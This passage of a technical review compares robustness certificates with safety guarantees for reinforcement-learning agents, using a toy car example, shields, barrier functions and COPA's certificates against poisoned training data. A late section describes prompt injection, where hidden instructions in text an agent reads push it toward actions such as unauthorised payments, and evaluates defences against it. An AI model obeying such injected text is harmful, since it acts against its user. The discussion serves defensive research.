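Policy smoothing, ReCePS and CROP's expectation bound all certify average return. Suppose one agent always has a return of 90, while another has a return of 100 in 99% of its episodes and −900 in the remaining 1%, which also averages 90. If the −900 stands for a serious accident, the two agents are very different, but a certificate on the average does not distinguish them.

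The same ambiguity affects the number 3 in the car example. The search proves that no run of policy B has a return below 3, which rules out a crash. A certified *average* of 3 is much weaker, because a car that earns 4 when it doesn't crash and −95 when it does can crash on 1% of its trips and still average 3.

A percentile of return reflects rare accidents only if it is low enough. The median is 90 for the steady agent and 100 for the risky one, so the risky agent looks better. The risky agent's 5th percentile is also 100, because accidents make up only 1% of its episodes. A percentile below the 1st would reveal them.

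A more sensitive measure is the average over the worst 5% of episodes, called the conditional value at risk. For the risky agent, these episodes are the 1% with −900 and another 4% with 100, which average −100. For the steady agent, the average is still 90. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, from September 2026, extends certified lower bounds to risk-sensitive objectives, which give bad outcomes more weight than a plain average.

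Such an extension is possible because Theorem 1 limits how far an attack can raise the probability of any bad outcome. It therefore also limits how much an attack can worsen any measure that depends only on these probabilities and gets worse as they rise. For example, if the adversary's budget is half of σ, an attack can raise the risky agent's chance of an accident from 1% to at most 3.4%.

| Measure | Steady agent | Risky agent, no attack | Risky agent, certified for B = 0.5σ |
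|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 90 | 90 | 66 |
| Median | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 5th percentile | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 90 | −100 | −578 |

The steady agent's values stay at 90 under attack, because by the theorem an attack cannot make an outcome possible if its probability was 0. The certified average differs between the two agents, since an attack makes rare accidents more frequent. The average of the worst 5% of outcomes separates them much more clearly, even without an attack.

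This depends on knowing how rare accidents are, and the number of sampled episodes limits how precisely that can be known. The inequality that Kumar and colleagues use for whole distributions of rewards allows an error of 1.4 percentage points with 10,000 episodes at 95% confidence. Because that error is larger than 1%, a steady agent with 10,000 perfect episodes could not prove by this method that its accident rate is below 1%. Counting accidents directly gives a tighter bound. If there are none in 10,000 episodes, the rate without an attack is below 0.03% at the same confidence.

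A risk-sensitive bound still mixes accidents with ordinary rewards, and someone has to choose both the percentage and the penalty. Only a lower bound on the return of every run avoids this. If that bound is higher than the best return possible in a run with a crash, it rules out crashes. In the car example, the best return with a crash is −95, so a bound of 3 rules them out. The reward is then an indirect way of specifying which states to avoid, and a certificate can be stated over those states directly.

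## Certificates on safety itself

The simplest certificate on safety itself covers a single decision. Someone lists the actions that would be dangerous in a given situation, and a verifier checks that the policy chooses none of them for any observation in a region around the actual one.

Marzari and colleagues, whose survey includes the example of the robot with an obstacle directly ahead, write such a property as a triple ⟨f, X, Y⟩, where f is the policy network, X is a region of possible inputs, and Y is the set of unsafe outputs. The policy violates the property if some x in X gives an output in Y. For the robot, X is an ℓ∞ ball around the readings it should get when the obstacle is ahead, and Y is the set of outputs in which "forward" has the highest of the three values.

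The car has a similar property. At a true distance of 2 m, with ε = 1 m, X is the range of readings from 1 to 3 m, and "go" is the unsafe action. In policy B's two-unit network, h₁ is 0 over this range and h₂ lies between 2 and 4, so "stop" leads by at least 2 and the property holds. Policy C's network has the outputs swapped, so "go" leads by at least 2 and the property fails on every reading. Bound propagation does the same arithmetic for both networks, and both pass an invariance check. Distinguishing them requires a person to specify that "go" is unsafe at 2 m.

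Two formulas in the survey could mislead someone who copies them. In the general definition, Y stands for the unsafe outputs, but in the robot example the condition for Y is that left or right beats forward, which describes the safe ones. In the definition for methods that compute a range of outputs, there is a violation only if the whole range is unsafe. This definition would not flag policy D at 2 m, because D stops on readings up to 2 m and goes only on higher ones. To prove safety, the range must contain no unsafe output.

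### When robustness and safety coincide

Marzari and colleagues remark that robustness and safety may coincide for a single decision. They are equivalent when the clean action is the only safe one, as it is for policy B at 2 m. Both checks then test whether "stop" beats "go" on every reading.

Every policy, even an erratic one, passes the safety check when no action is unsafe, as with the car at 10 m. The survey's robot lies between these cases because it may turn left or right but must not go forward.

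Safety is the weaker requirement here, but it can be harder to prove. Suppose a sensor reading x runs from 0 to 1, left's lead over forward is 2 − 3x, and right's lead over forward is 3x − 1. Each lead can be as low as −1, so neither turn beats forward over the whole range. A verifier can split the range in half and show that left leads by at least 0.5 on the lower half and right by at least 0.5 on the upper half, which proves that forward is never chosen. Many verifiers split the region repeatedly, and in the worst case the number of pieces grows exponentially.

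Some methods go further and look for all the inputs that lead to an unsafe action. For policy D at 2 m, these are the readings above 2 m, half of the possible range. The survey compares such methods on VCAS, a test problem from aircraft collision avoidance. An exact method took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate one called PREMAP found 90.8% of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds. Developers can use a partial result like this to see where a policy needs more training, but it doesn't prove that the policy is safe everywhere else.

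### Safe for every possible true state

These checks start from a known true state and cover the readings that could occur there. A car on the road has the reading and doesn't know its true distance. If it reads x metres, the distance may be anything from x − 1 to x + 1 m, so an action is certain to be safe only if it is safe at all of those distances:

Allowed(ŝ) = the actions that belong to Safe(s) for every true state s with ŝ in B(s)

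"Go" is safe when the true distance is above 2 m, so the car may go only on readings above 3 m. It may always stop. Policy B goes on readings of 4 m or more, so it complies by a margin of 1 m. Policies A, C and D go on a reading of 2.5 m, so they break the rule.

A policy obeys this rule on every reading exactly when it takes a safe action at every true state under every allowed error, because both statements cover the same pairs of state and reading. The two can differ when a check covers only some states. Starting from 9 m, policy D can only be at 9, 7, 5, 3 or 1 m, and it is safe at all of them with errors of up to 1 m. Starting from 10 m, it can reach 2 m and crash. A reading of 2.5 m is possible in both cases, so a car with no record of its starting point has to stop.

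A safety check run while the car is driving needs no bounds on the network, because the policy has already chosen an action for the current reading. The check is only whether that action is safe at every distance the car might be from the wall. Policy A fails this check near the wall even though its certified radius is unlimited, and a network with a tiny certified radius can pass it every time.

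The rule can forbid safe actions. A car that correctly reads 3 m must stop, even though going would leave it safely at 1 m. In other tasks, the rule may allow no action at all. Suppose a railway crosses the road between 3 and 4.5 m from the wall, and the car must not stop on the tracks. A car that knows its distance always has a safe action. But a car that reads 2.5 m may be at 1.5 m, where going would crash it, or at 3.5 m, where it must not stop. The rule allows no action for any reading from 2 to 3 m.

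Remembering an earlier reading sometimes resolves this. If the reading was 5.2 m before the car's last move, the car was at least 4.2 m away then and is at least 2.2 m away now. With a new reading of 2.5 m, it must be between 2.2 and 3.5 m away, where going is safe.

### Certifying a whole run

Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy that is robust at every step can still become unsafe as errors build up over a long run. This can't happen if the list of actions is finite, the environment is deterministic, and every action along a safe run is certified not to change. Continuous actions, however, can each change slightly, and the changes can add up. For example, the car that always moves half the distance it reads never reaches the wall if its readings are correct. If every reading is 1 m too high, a car that starts 5.5 m from the wall moves to 2.25 m, then to 0.625 m, and then hits the wall,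 even though each move is at most 0.5 m longer than it would be with a correct reading from the same position.

In their paper on certifying safety, Wu and colleagues certify whole runs for agents with a finite list of actions. Their agent receives a camera image, predicts the positions of other vehicles from it, and feeds these predictions to a Q-network. The true state is known during training and testing but not in operation, and the unsafe states are a set of true states. The algorithm, called TASC (tree-based adversarial safety certification), looks for the largest perturbation size at which no attack can make the agent unsafe within a fixed number of steps:

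1. It simulates the clean run. If that run enters an unsafe state, the algorithm returns 0.
2. It takes the next ε from a preset list and works out, at each state along the run, which actions an attack might cause. It first bounds the predicted positions and then the Q-values over those positions. An action is impossible if its highest possible Q-value is below the lowest possible value of some other action.
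3. For each newly possible action, it simulates what follows under the clean policy. If that is safe, it examines the states on the new branch in the same way.
4. If a branch reaches an unsafe state, it returns the previous ε. Otherwise it repeats the process with a larger ε.

The tree contains every run that an attacker could cause, because the action sets leave out only actions that are provably impossible. If no branch is unsafe, no attack of that size can succeed. Loose bounds add branches that could never occur, which can make the result too low but never too high. If the action sets are exact, the result and the true limit differ by at most one step in the list of attack sizes. The search resembles the one in CROP, but it looks for an unsafe state instead of the lowest return.

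The table shows the results of applying the algorithm to the car with exact action sets, ten steps and ε increasing by 0.5 m at a time.

| Policy | Actions provably unchanged from 10 m, ε = 1 m | Certified safe error, starting at 10 m | Certified safe error, starting at 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 90% | 1.5 m | 1.5 m |
| C | 100% | 6 m | 0 |
| D | 40% | 0 | 0 |

Policy A gets 0 because it crashes into the wall even without an attack. Policy D drives safely on correct readings but also gets 0, because the smallest error on the list is enough to make it crash. A result of 0 therefore doesn't show whether a policy is safe without an attack.

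Policy C has the largest certified error from 10 m because it never moves, so a safety certificate needs to be reported with a measure of performance.

The result also depends on the number of steps checked. Even policy A, which gets an ε of 0 in a five-step check, would get the largest ε on the list in a four-step check, because four moves take the car only from 10 m to 2 m.

The published outline of TASC, read literally, is unsafe because it stops exploring below a state if a larger ε adds no new action there. Suppose a car drives forward only when it reads 5 m or more, and the algorithm tests errors of up to 1, 2 and 3 m. With accurate readings, the car drives from 10 m to 4 m in 2 m steps and waits there. Raising the error from 2 m to 3 m adds no new action at 10, 8, 6 or 4 m, so the outlined algorithm would certify 3 m. But smaller errors can already take the car from 4 m to 2 m, where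 an error of 3 m can make it read 5 m and drive into the wall. The algorithm has to recheck the branches it opened at smaller errors, as the soundness proof assumes.

### TASC in a driving simulator

Wu and colleagues tested three scenarios with 5, 10 and 15 steps. In *Highway*, all vehicles travel in the same direction on three lanes. In *Twoway*, they travel in opposite directions on two lanes. *Exit* adds an exit lane and a reward of 1 for taking it. A state is unsafe if the car hits another vehicle or comes within 1 unit of one.

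At 5 steps, TASC explored less than 5% of the tree of all possible action sequences, and often less than 1%. At 10 steps it explored less than 0.01%, and at 15 steps less than 0.001%. The share shrinks partly because Wu and colleagues capped the search at 500 states, whereas a full 15-step tree with five actions, for example, has about 38 billion. The search also stops early when it finds a crash, so a small share could mean either that attacks open up few branches or that the policy failed quickly. More usefully, the search reached its cap in only a few cases, so the method is practical at these lengths.

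Agents without adversarial training reliably earned high average rewards on clean observations but had no meaningful safety certificate. Training on attacked observations didn't produce one either, and often lowered the reward. The bound-based loss of Oikarinen and colleagues and separate bound-based training of the position predictor and the Q-network each did well in some scenarios and poorly in others. Only a combination of the two did consistently well on both reward and certified safety.

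As with the certification rates on Atari, a low certificate may mean that the network is hard to verify rather than easy to attack. Still, an operator could not have told from the rewards alone which agents had a proof of safety.

Liu and colleagues address the same problem using the expected total cost of entering unsafe states. They point out that if this cost stays below the threshold κ under the most damaging attacker, it stays below κ under every attacker with the same ε. This is true by definition, but the most damaging attacker is hard to find, and a search for attacks can miss it.

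### Barrier functions

TASC tests a policy after training, whereas control engineers often restrict the actions while the system is running, using a control barrier function. This is a function h of the true state, with h ≥ 0 only in the states where the system should stay. In each of those states, some available action must limit how fast h falls, so that h never drops below 0.

Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, call such a function a safety certificate. Such a certificate can show that a system can stay safe without showing that a particular policy keeps it safe. Because the car can always stop, it has a barrier function whichever policy is driving.

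For systems that move in steps, an action is acceptable if

h(next state) ≥ β(h(present state))

where β is 0 at 0 and strictly increasing. Suppose the car must stay at least 1 m from the wall, so h(d) = d − 1, and let β(r) = r/2. Stopping is always acceptable. Going requires d − 3 ≥ (d − 1)/2, which means d ≥ 5 m. With β much closer to zero, the car could go from just over 3 m.

The rule applies to the true distance, which the car can't measure exactly. With β near zero, a car that reads 3.1 m when it is really at 2.1 m would go and end up 0.1 m from the wall. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) addresses this problem, where the controller uses an estimate but the condition must hold for the unknown true state. For the car, checking every distance within 1 m of the reading is enough. With β(r) = r/2, it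 may then go only on readings of 6 m or more.

In continuous time, the condition limits the rate at which h can fall. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, add a margin to it:

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h) + γ₁y + γ₂y²

Here y measures how strongly the control input affects h, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. An error in the estimate makes the controller apply a slightly wrong input. If the input is off by at most e, the rate of change of h drops by at most e × y. The γ₁ term offsets this drop when e is at most γ₁, so h stays at or above 0.

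For larger errors, the guarantee weakens gradually. If α(h) = h, then h cannot fall below −(e − γ₁)²/(4γ₂). With γ₁ = γ₂ = 1 and e = 1.4, this bound is −0.04.

An engineer can build this controller without knowing how large the estimation errors will be, but needs a bound on them to calculate the exact guarantee. The earlier measurement-robust barrier function builds the error bound into the controller, and may not exist if the error is too large. In the new method, very large values of γ₁ and γ₂ make the controller react sharply to small changes in the estimate, which can reduce the error it tolerates.

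Nanayakkara and colleagues simulated a robot that had to stay in a corridor while following a path that sometimes left it. They corrupted the estimate so that the robot always appeared further inside the safe area than it was. An ordinary barrier function failed with an error of only 0.1. Controllers with both margin terms kept the robot inside up to some error size. But with γ₁ = γ₂ = 2 and an error of 0.1, the robot stayed near the middle of the corridor instead of trying to follow the path.

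The new type is guaranteed to exist wherever an ordinary barrier function does, if the control input has no limit. Real brakes have limits, so the safe set has to allow for them. In an example by Wang and colleagues, a vehicle on a race track has to stay farther from the edge as its speed increases. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) handles both limited inputs and estimation errors by keeping the *estimated* state inside a smaller set, so that the true state stays in the safe set.

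A related method computes a Q-function for safety. Q_s(d, a) is the smallest distance to the unsafe states over the whole future if the car takes action a now and then acts as safely as possible. For the car, Q_s(d, go) = d − 2 and Q_s(d, stop) = d. If the sensor reads x, the value of "go" is at least x − 3, which gives the 3 m rule again. Computing Q_s accurately is practical only for systems with few variables. For larger systems, researchers train a network to approximate Q_s, and that network must then be verified.

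### Shields

A shield checks each action before the agent carries it out. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three types. Masking lets the agent choose only among safe actions, replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, and projection picks the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed. Their shield uses replacement. It accepts an action only if a given fallback controller can keep the system safe starting from any state that might follow. The guarantee holds only if the system's initial state is also one from which that controller can keep it safe.

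With a shield that treats distance readings as exact, policy A goes on readings above 2 m and stops otherwise. It then drives exactly like policy D and is safe when the readings are correct. But at a true distance of 2 m, a reading of 2.5 m makes the shield allow the fatal move. A shield that allows "go" only on readings above 3 m prevents this. It makes policy A safe from any starting distance with errors of up to 1 m, although the policy's network hasn't changed.

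Shields can make an agent less effective, and it may swing back and forth at the edge of the safe region or never finish its task. Jin and colleagues reduce this problem by looking several steps ahead and choosing the replacement action that is likely to work best. In their small grid worlds, even short look-aheads could be enough to find the best path.

In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents had to cross a grid without slipping into lava. An agent without a shield reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training, while agents with shields rarely slipped in.

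*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) applies shields to agents that can't see the whole state. After an initial period of training with the shield, the agents stayed safe in tests even when the researchers switched it off. This is encouraging evidence about the training, but the guarantee came from the shield and doesn't hold without it.

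### Shields with imperfect perception

In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) apply the rule that an action must be safe for every possible true state, but they use conformal prediction instead of assuming a maximum error. Conformal prediction compares a network's predictions with known answers on a calibration set, then outputs a set of candidate states for each new image. The set contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield allows an action only if it is acceptable for every candidate.

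The probability holds only if new images resemble the calibration images, so it doesn't cover an attacker who designs misleading images. It also applies to each image separately. If errors were independent, all the sets in a 30-step run would contain the true state only 21% of the time, though a miss might not cause an accident.

The shield itself is probabilistic as well. It allows an action if the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a few steps, given the safest behaviour afterwards, is at most λ. Scarbro and colleagues prove that with perfect perception, and as long as some action is always allowed, the chance of reaching an unsafe state in n steps is at most

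1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

The smallest λ in their tests was 0.1 and the longest run was 30 steps, which gives an upper bound on risk of about 96%. To guarantee a risk below 1% over 30 steps, λ would have to be about 0.0003. The theorem also does not cover imperfect perception, because the shield changes which states the agent visits and the calibration images may no longer be representative. The researchers leave a guarantee for that case to future work.

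The shield was tested on a simulated robot that stood in for an aeroplane following the centre line of a taxiway. A network classified each camera image into one of 15 combinations of position and heading. The new shield generally reduced failures compared with an ordinary shield, which used only the network's single best guess. But raising the required probability from 95% to 99% or more made the candidate sets larger, and the robot very often had no allowed action left. At 95%, the robot got stuck less often and completed more runs than with the ordinary shield.

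*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with uncertainty about the environment and requires a shield to be "non-blocking", so that some allowed action remains whatever permitted transition occurs. On a road that may be icy, where "go" moves the car either 2 m or 6 m, a shield that covers both cases allows "go" only when the true distance is above 6 m. If readings can be off by up to 1 m, the reading must be above 7 m. This shield is non-blocking because the car can always stop. It would have to override Policy B, which goes at 4 m.

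### What someone has to supply

Each method needs information about danger that the network doesn't contain.

| Method | Unsafe states or actions | Simulator or model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check of one decision | a list of unsafe actions for the region | none | the network, ε |
| TASC | a test that recognises an unsafe state | a deterministic simulator that can continue from any state | the network, a known start, a number of steps |
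| Barrier function | a set of permitted states | equations of motion | an error bound, to calculate the guarantee |
| Shield | a safety specification | a model of what each action may lead to | a fallback or another allowed action, a safe start |

Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026) write in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* that shields require either a monitor and a certified backup controller or a model and a safety specification. Their method needs no model. It switches between a learned policy and a fallback controller that provably reaches a goal, and it keeps the guarantee of reaching the goal. However, it doesn't prevent the system from passing through unsafe states on the way.

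Testing may reveal an error in the model, such as a car sliding further than predicted. An omission from the specification is harder to notice because every check still passes. Suppose the railway tracks lie between 3 and 4.5 m from the wall, but the specification only requires the car not to hit the wall. Policy B meets this requirement with reading errors of up to 1 m, and TASC certifies it. But when the car is 4 m from the wall, low readings can keep it on the tracks indefinitely.

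## How claims about certified agents blur the difference

Papers on certified agents usually describe a danger in the introduction, such as a car crash, and then prove a theorem that an action cannot change. They rarely claim outright that an unchanged action is safe, but they leave the reader to work out how much of the danger the theorem removes.

### The introduction and the theorem

Zhang and colleagues open with the car that hits a wall because its GPS reading is wrong. They write that a policy that isn't robust to such errors "can lead to catastrophic failures", and they study the worst case to "ensure safety". But for a DQN, their method certifies only that the action stays the same, and policy A, which never reacts to reading errors, still crashes.

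Their appendix on certificates is much more careful. If every action in a run is certified, they write, the accumulated reward "is not changed given the specific initial conditions for testing". This compares the reward only with the agent's own clean reward, and only for the starting conditions in the test. For continuous actions, they say an attacker may be able to make the agent misbehave if its action can change a lot, but they don't claim that a small possible change prevents misbehaviour. The introduction gives the example of the car and the wall without mentioning any of these limits.

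The abstract of *CROP* also starts from "safety-critical domains such as autonomous vehicles". Wu and colleagues name their criterion "per-state action stability", which accurately describes what they prove. But elsewhere they write as if the clean action were right. They describe an attacker who wants "to cause the policy to select suboptimal actions", and they write that "the optimal action" stays the same when the perturbation is smaller than the certified radius. That action is optimal only in the sense that it has the highest smoothed Q-value, as "go" does for policy C at 2 m from the wall.

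The same shift occurs in *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025), whose subtitle is "Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning with Certified Radius Maximization". Its argument is that a larger gap between the best and second-best Q-values under the optimal policy gives a larger certified radius. But the training loss widens the gap between the two actions that the network *predicts* to be best. If the network wrongly predicts that going is best at 2 m, the loss increases the margin in favor of going. As with the SA-DQN penalty, the correct choice has to come from the ordinary training objective.

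*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* proves a guarantee that is closer to its motivation. Its examples are driving, healthcare and robotic control, where wrong decisions can have serious consequences, and its certificates bound a risk-sensitive return, which accidents lower if the reward penalizes them. The paper also reports that risk-averse training generally led to higher certified bounds than risk-neutral training, especially when the attacker had a large budget. This suggests that it is worthwhile to train for the property one wants to certify.

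The other introductions are defensible too. An introduction has to explain why a problem matters, and stability does matter for safety. The papers also state their definitions. The misunderstanding probably starts later, when someone repeats the motivation and the word "certified" but leaves out the definition.

A few authors address the problem directly. In their paper on certifying safety, Wu and colleagues write that earlier work on robustness had treated safety only as "abstractly embedded in the reward signal", mixed with other goals such as efficiency. They call this conflation "consequential", because an operator under attack cares much more about avoiding a crash than about arriving on time. Marzari and colleagues list robustness and safety in separate columns in their table of verification tools, and some tools can verify only one of the two. U/L-Dist, which computes bounds on a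 network's outputs, can verify robustness but not safety, while Neural Lyapunov, a method based on control theory, can verify safety but not robustness.

### Poisoned training data

Certificates about training data have the same gap. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from logged runs without trying out actions itself, so an attacker can influence it by adding, deleting or replacing runs. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) certifies policies against such poisoning. Here too, one of the criteria is per-state action stability, which requires that in a given state, the policy trained on the poisoned data takes the same action as the policy trained on the clean data, as long as the datasets differ by at most K runs. Adding or removing a run counts as one difference, and replacing a run counts as two.

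The simplest of their methods divides the logged runs into parts, trains one policy on each part and has the policies vote on every action. A fixed rule assigns each run to a part based only on that run, so changing one run cannot move the others. Adding or removing a run can therefore change only one of the votes on an action. Moving a vote from the winning action to the runner-up shrinks the lead by two, so adding or removing K runs cannot change the action if the lead is more than 2K.

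Suppose ten policies vote on what the car should do 2 m from the wall, and all vote to stop. The lead is ten votes, so the action is certified for K = 4. All ten could easily vote to go instead if the logged reward didn't count crashes, and the certificate would be the same.

If the certified action were unsafe, the certificate would be bad news. It proves that the action stays the same for every dataset that differs from the original by at most four runs. That protects the action from an attacker, but it also means that a developer cannot correct it by adding four runs in which the car stops in time.

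Wu and colleagues write that action stability "is important for guaranteeing the safety of the policy at critical states", and give the example of braking for pedestrians. This is right if the clean policy brakes, but if it doesn't, the certificate shows that it will keep failing to brake.

How the votes are combined can also change the clean policy. One version of COPA adds up the votes from the last few states, because good actions are often similar from one moment to the next, and this can give the winning action a larger lead. Suppose all ten policies vote to go at 6 m and 4 m and to stop at 2 m. With a window of three states, the car at 2 m has 20 votes for going and 10 for stopping, so it hits the wall, although all ten policies voted to stop there. The lead is 10 votes, and an attacker who changes one policy can shift it by at most four, so the action that causes the crash is certified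 for K = 2.

The example violates the assumption that good actions change slowly. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the window requires knowledge of the task. At each step, another version of COPA picks the window with the largest average lead. At 2 m that window contains only the current state, so the car stops.

COPA's second criterion is a lower bound on total reward, which Wu and colleagues describe as a direct guarantee of worst-case overall performance. This is fair if the reward measures what matters. Both criteria apply only if the agent's observations are correct once it is in use, so neither protects against a faulty sensor.

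### "Robust", rates and rankings

Part of the confusion comes from the word "robust", which has several meanings in this literature. In *CROP*, the robustness of an action is a perturbation size. The paper also calls a training method "empirically robust" if its agents have held up well in experiments. Its conclusion that "certain empirically robust RL methods are certifiably robust for specific RL environments" uses both senses. In the paper on risk-sensitive returns, a "robustness certification" is a theoretical guarantee such as a lower bound. Most people outside the field would expect a "certifiably robust" car to cope with bad sensors without crashing, which only a safety certificate proves.

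A percentage adds to the problem because it looks like a measure of reliability. The BankHeist agent's action certification rate of 98.4% could easily be misread to mean that it acts correctly 98.4% of the time. Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by printing the rate directly below the agent's scores with and without an attack, where a reader can also see how the ordinary DQN did. That comparison is lost if someone quotes only the rate, and even the scores don't measure how often the agent fails.

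Failure rates matter more for driving. *CROP* includes tests in a driving simulator, and its public leaderboard has four sets of charts for them. One set plots the certified radius over 30 time steps, with links to the clean performance. The other three plot lower bounds on the reward, with the results of real attacks alongside. Including the clean performance and the attack results is good practice, but none of the four sets plots how often the car crashes.

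The leaderboard does not rank the methods by a single number, but the paper ranks them using the radius charts. It calls Oikarinen and colleagues' RadialRL the "most certifiably robust" method on Freeway and the bound-trained version of SA-DQN the most robust on Pong. It reports clean performance in a separate figure. Every method had much larger radii on Freeway than on Pong, and Wu and colleagues conclude that Freeway is the more stable game. A large radius on one game is therefore of little use for comparing an agent with agents trained on another.

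Ranking policies by radius can go badly wrong, as the car example shows. This table ranks the four policies by their average radius over the first five steps from 10 m.

| Rank | Policy | Average radius | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | unlimited | hits the wall |
| 2 | C | 6 m | never moves |
| 3 | D | 4 m | stops at 2 m, where a slightly high reading makes it crash |
| 4 | B | 2.8 m | reaches 2 m and cannot crash with errors of up to 1 m |

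The best policy, B, ranks last by average radius. At each of the first four steps, D's radius is 2 m larger than B's because D has a smaller safety margin and stops 2 m closer to the wall. B has the larger radius only at the fifth step, at 2 m, where D's radius is zero. Averaged over the five steps, D's larger radii at the safe distances outweigh its failure at the dangerous one.

### Guarantees for language-model agents

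Agents built on language models also have provable defences. These agents read documents, emails and web pages, and act through tools, for example by sending messages or making payments. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read. This changes the agent's input but not the user's request, just as a false GPS reading does not change the true position.

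Several defences have the agent's own model write rules that ordinary code then enforces. The rules can be a program, a list of permissions, a graph of dependencies between steps, or a list of constraints. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested such defences with 15 openly available models, 13 of which were small, with between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters. With Progent, 14 of the models wrote rules that left room for attacks, compared with 13 with IPIGuard and 11 with DRIFT. With CaMeL, the programs failed to run in up to 68% of episodes.

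Code can enforce a rule perfectly and still let through an attack that the rule allows. Training a Q-network to keep its own top action is similarly circular, because in both cases the agent sets the standard it has to meet. These results mostly concern small models, and larger ones may write better rules.

Xu and colleagues propose a defence in which the model doesn't write the rules. Their stated guarantee has two parts. The first is that "injected text cannot add a write" (an action that changes something, such as a payment). The second is that the details of every write, such as who gets a payment and how much, must appear in the user's own request. In 13,935 episodes of AgentDojo, a set of tasks for testing agents against injected text, every attack failed.

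The first part, much like an invariance certificate, compares the agent's behaviour with what it would do without the injected text, so an agent that already makes bad payments could go on making them. The second part is stronger because its standard comes from the user's request, not from the model. But it doesn't show that the agent carries out the request correctly. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay Anna €50 and Ben €500. The second part rules out paying a stranger or paying anyone €5,000. Read literally, it doesn't rule out paying Anna €500, because the user stated both the name and the amount. Neither part rules out that the agent pays nobody, or that the user gave the wrong amount. Showing that the agent completes its tasks properly requires separate tests without an attack.

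### Definitions in the standards

The international standard on formal proofs about neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023), separates stability from correctness. It has a clause each on stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability. Its introduction gives the example of a network that labels an image "car", where the question is whether modifying a pixel could change the label. That question applies whether or not the image shows a car.

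In a draft of that standard, ISO/IEC (2022) defined stability as the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change, and sensitivity as the extent to which the output varies. According to the notes, a stable network doesn't respond to noise, while a sensitive one responds to informative changes. Policy A is perfectly stable and not sensitive at all. Stability and sensitivity are harder to tell apart in other policies, because a lower reading can come from a sensor error or from real movement towards the wall.

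The next part, 24029-3, is a draft on statistical tests. ISO/IEC (2025) define stability there as a system's ability "to produce invariant output under specified perturbations on input", and robustness as its ability to "maintain its level of performance". They describe performance as a separate property, which another standard calls "functional correctness". In these terms, a proof that an action cannot change is a certificate of stability, the word *CROP* and *COPA* also use. The draft dates from December 2025, when it was still open for comments, so the wording may change.

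One test in the draft compares a system's performance in expected and unexpected conditions. The system counts as robust if its performance drops by less than a preset threshold. Policy A would pass because it hits the wall on every trip in both conditions, so its performance doesn't drop at all. This is consistent with the draft's definitions, since performance is measured separately, but a pass is useful only alongside that measurement.

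However, the draft isn't fully consistent, because it also describes adversarial robustness as the ability to "maintain correct outputs" on inputs designed to cause errors. In this sense, policy A is not robust at 2 m, because it has no correct output there to maintain. Anyone who cites the draft when calling an agent "robust" therefore still has to say which sense they mean.

Some methods estimate the smallest perturbation needed to change a network's decision. ISO/IEC recommend using the results to compare networks, not as an absolute assessment. The ranking of the four cars shows that even such a comparison can mislead if it leaves out performance. The ISO/IEC draft also covers reachability, meaning whether an agent controlled by the network can get into a given set of states. Of the listed properties, reachability is the closest to a safety certificate. ISO/IEC warn that statistical tests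 may miss some of the sequences of actions that lead to those states.

### Questions to ask about a claim

Anyone who reads that an agent is certified can ask four questions.

1. Unchanged relative to what? In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the reference is the agent's own action on clean observations. In COPA, it is the policy trained on clean data, and in CapLite, it is partly the user's request. With randomized smoothing, it is the smoothed policy's own action.
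2. At which states? A certification rate should come with the starting points and the number of steps of the test episodes.
3. Under which ε, and in which norm? The perturbation set should include the errors that the agent will meet in use. A certificate for errors of up to 1 m is no help if the GPS is sometimes wrong by 5 m. For poisoned data, the equivalent question is how many runs the attacker can change.
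4. What is the evidence that the clean policy is safe? A useful answer includes the number of test episodes, what counted as a failure, how many failures there were, and whether the developer also used those episodes to choose the policy.

For the fully certified Freeway agent, the first three answers are its own clean actions, the frames of 50 test episodes, and a change of up to 1/255 in every pixel value. The fourth is an average score, which was lower than the ordinary DQN's. An average score is enough to answer the fourth question for a video game, but not for a car.

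COPA's remark about pedestrians is a good candidate for rewriting, because it moves from stability to safety in a single sentence. An accurate version would be longer:

> In each state where we computed K, if the policy trained on clean data brakes for a pedestrian, the policy trained on poisoned data also brakes, as long as the two datasets differ by at most K runs and the car's observations are correct. We have not proved that the policy trained on clean data brakes, or that it brakes early enough. Showing that requires separate tests or a safety certificate.
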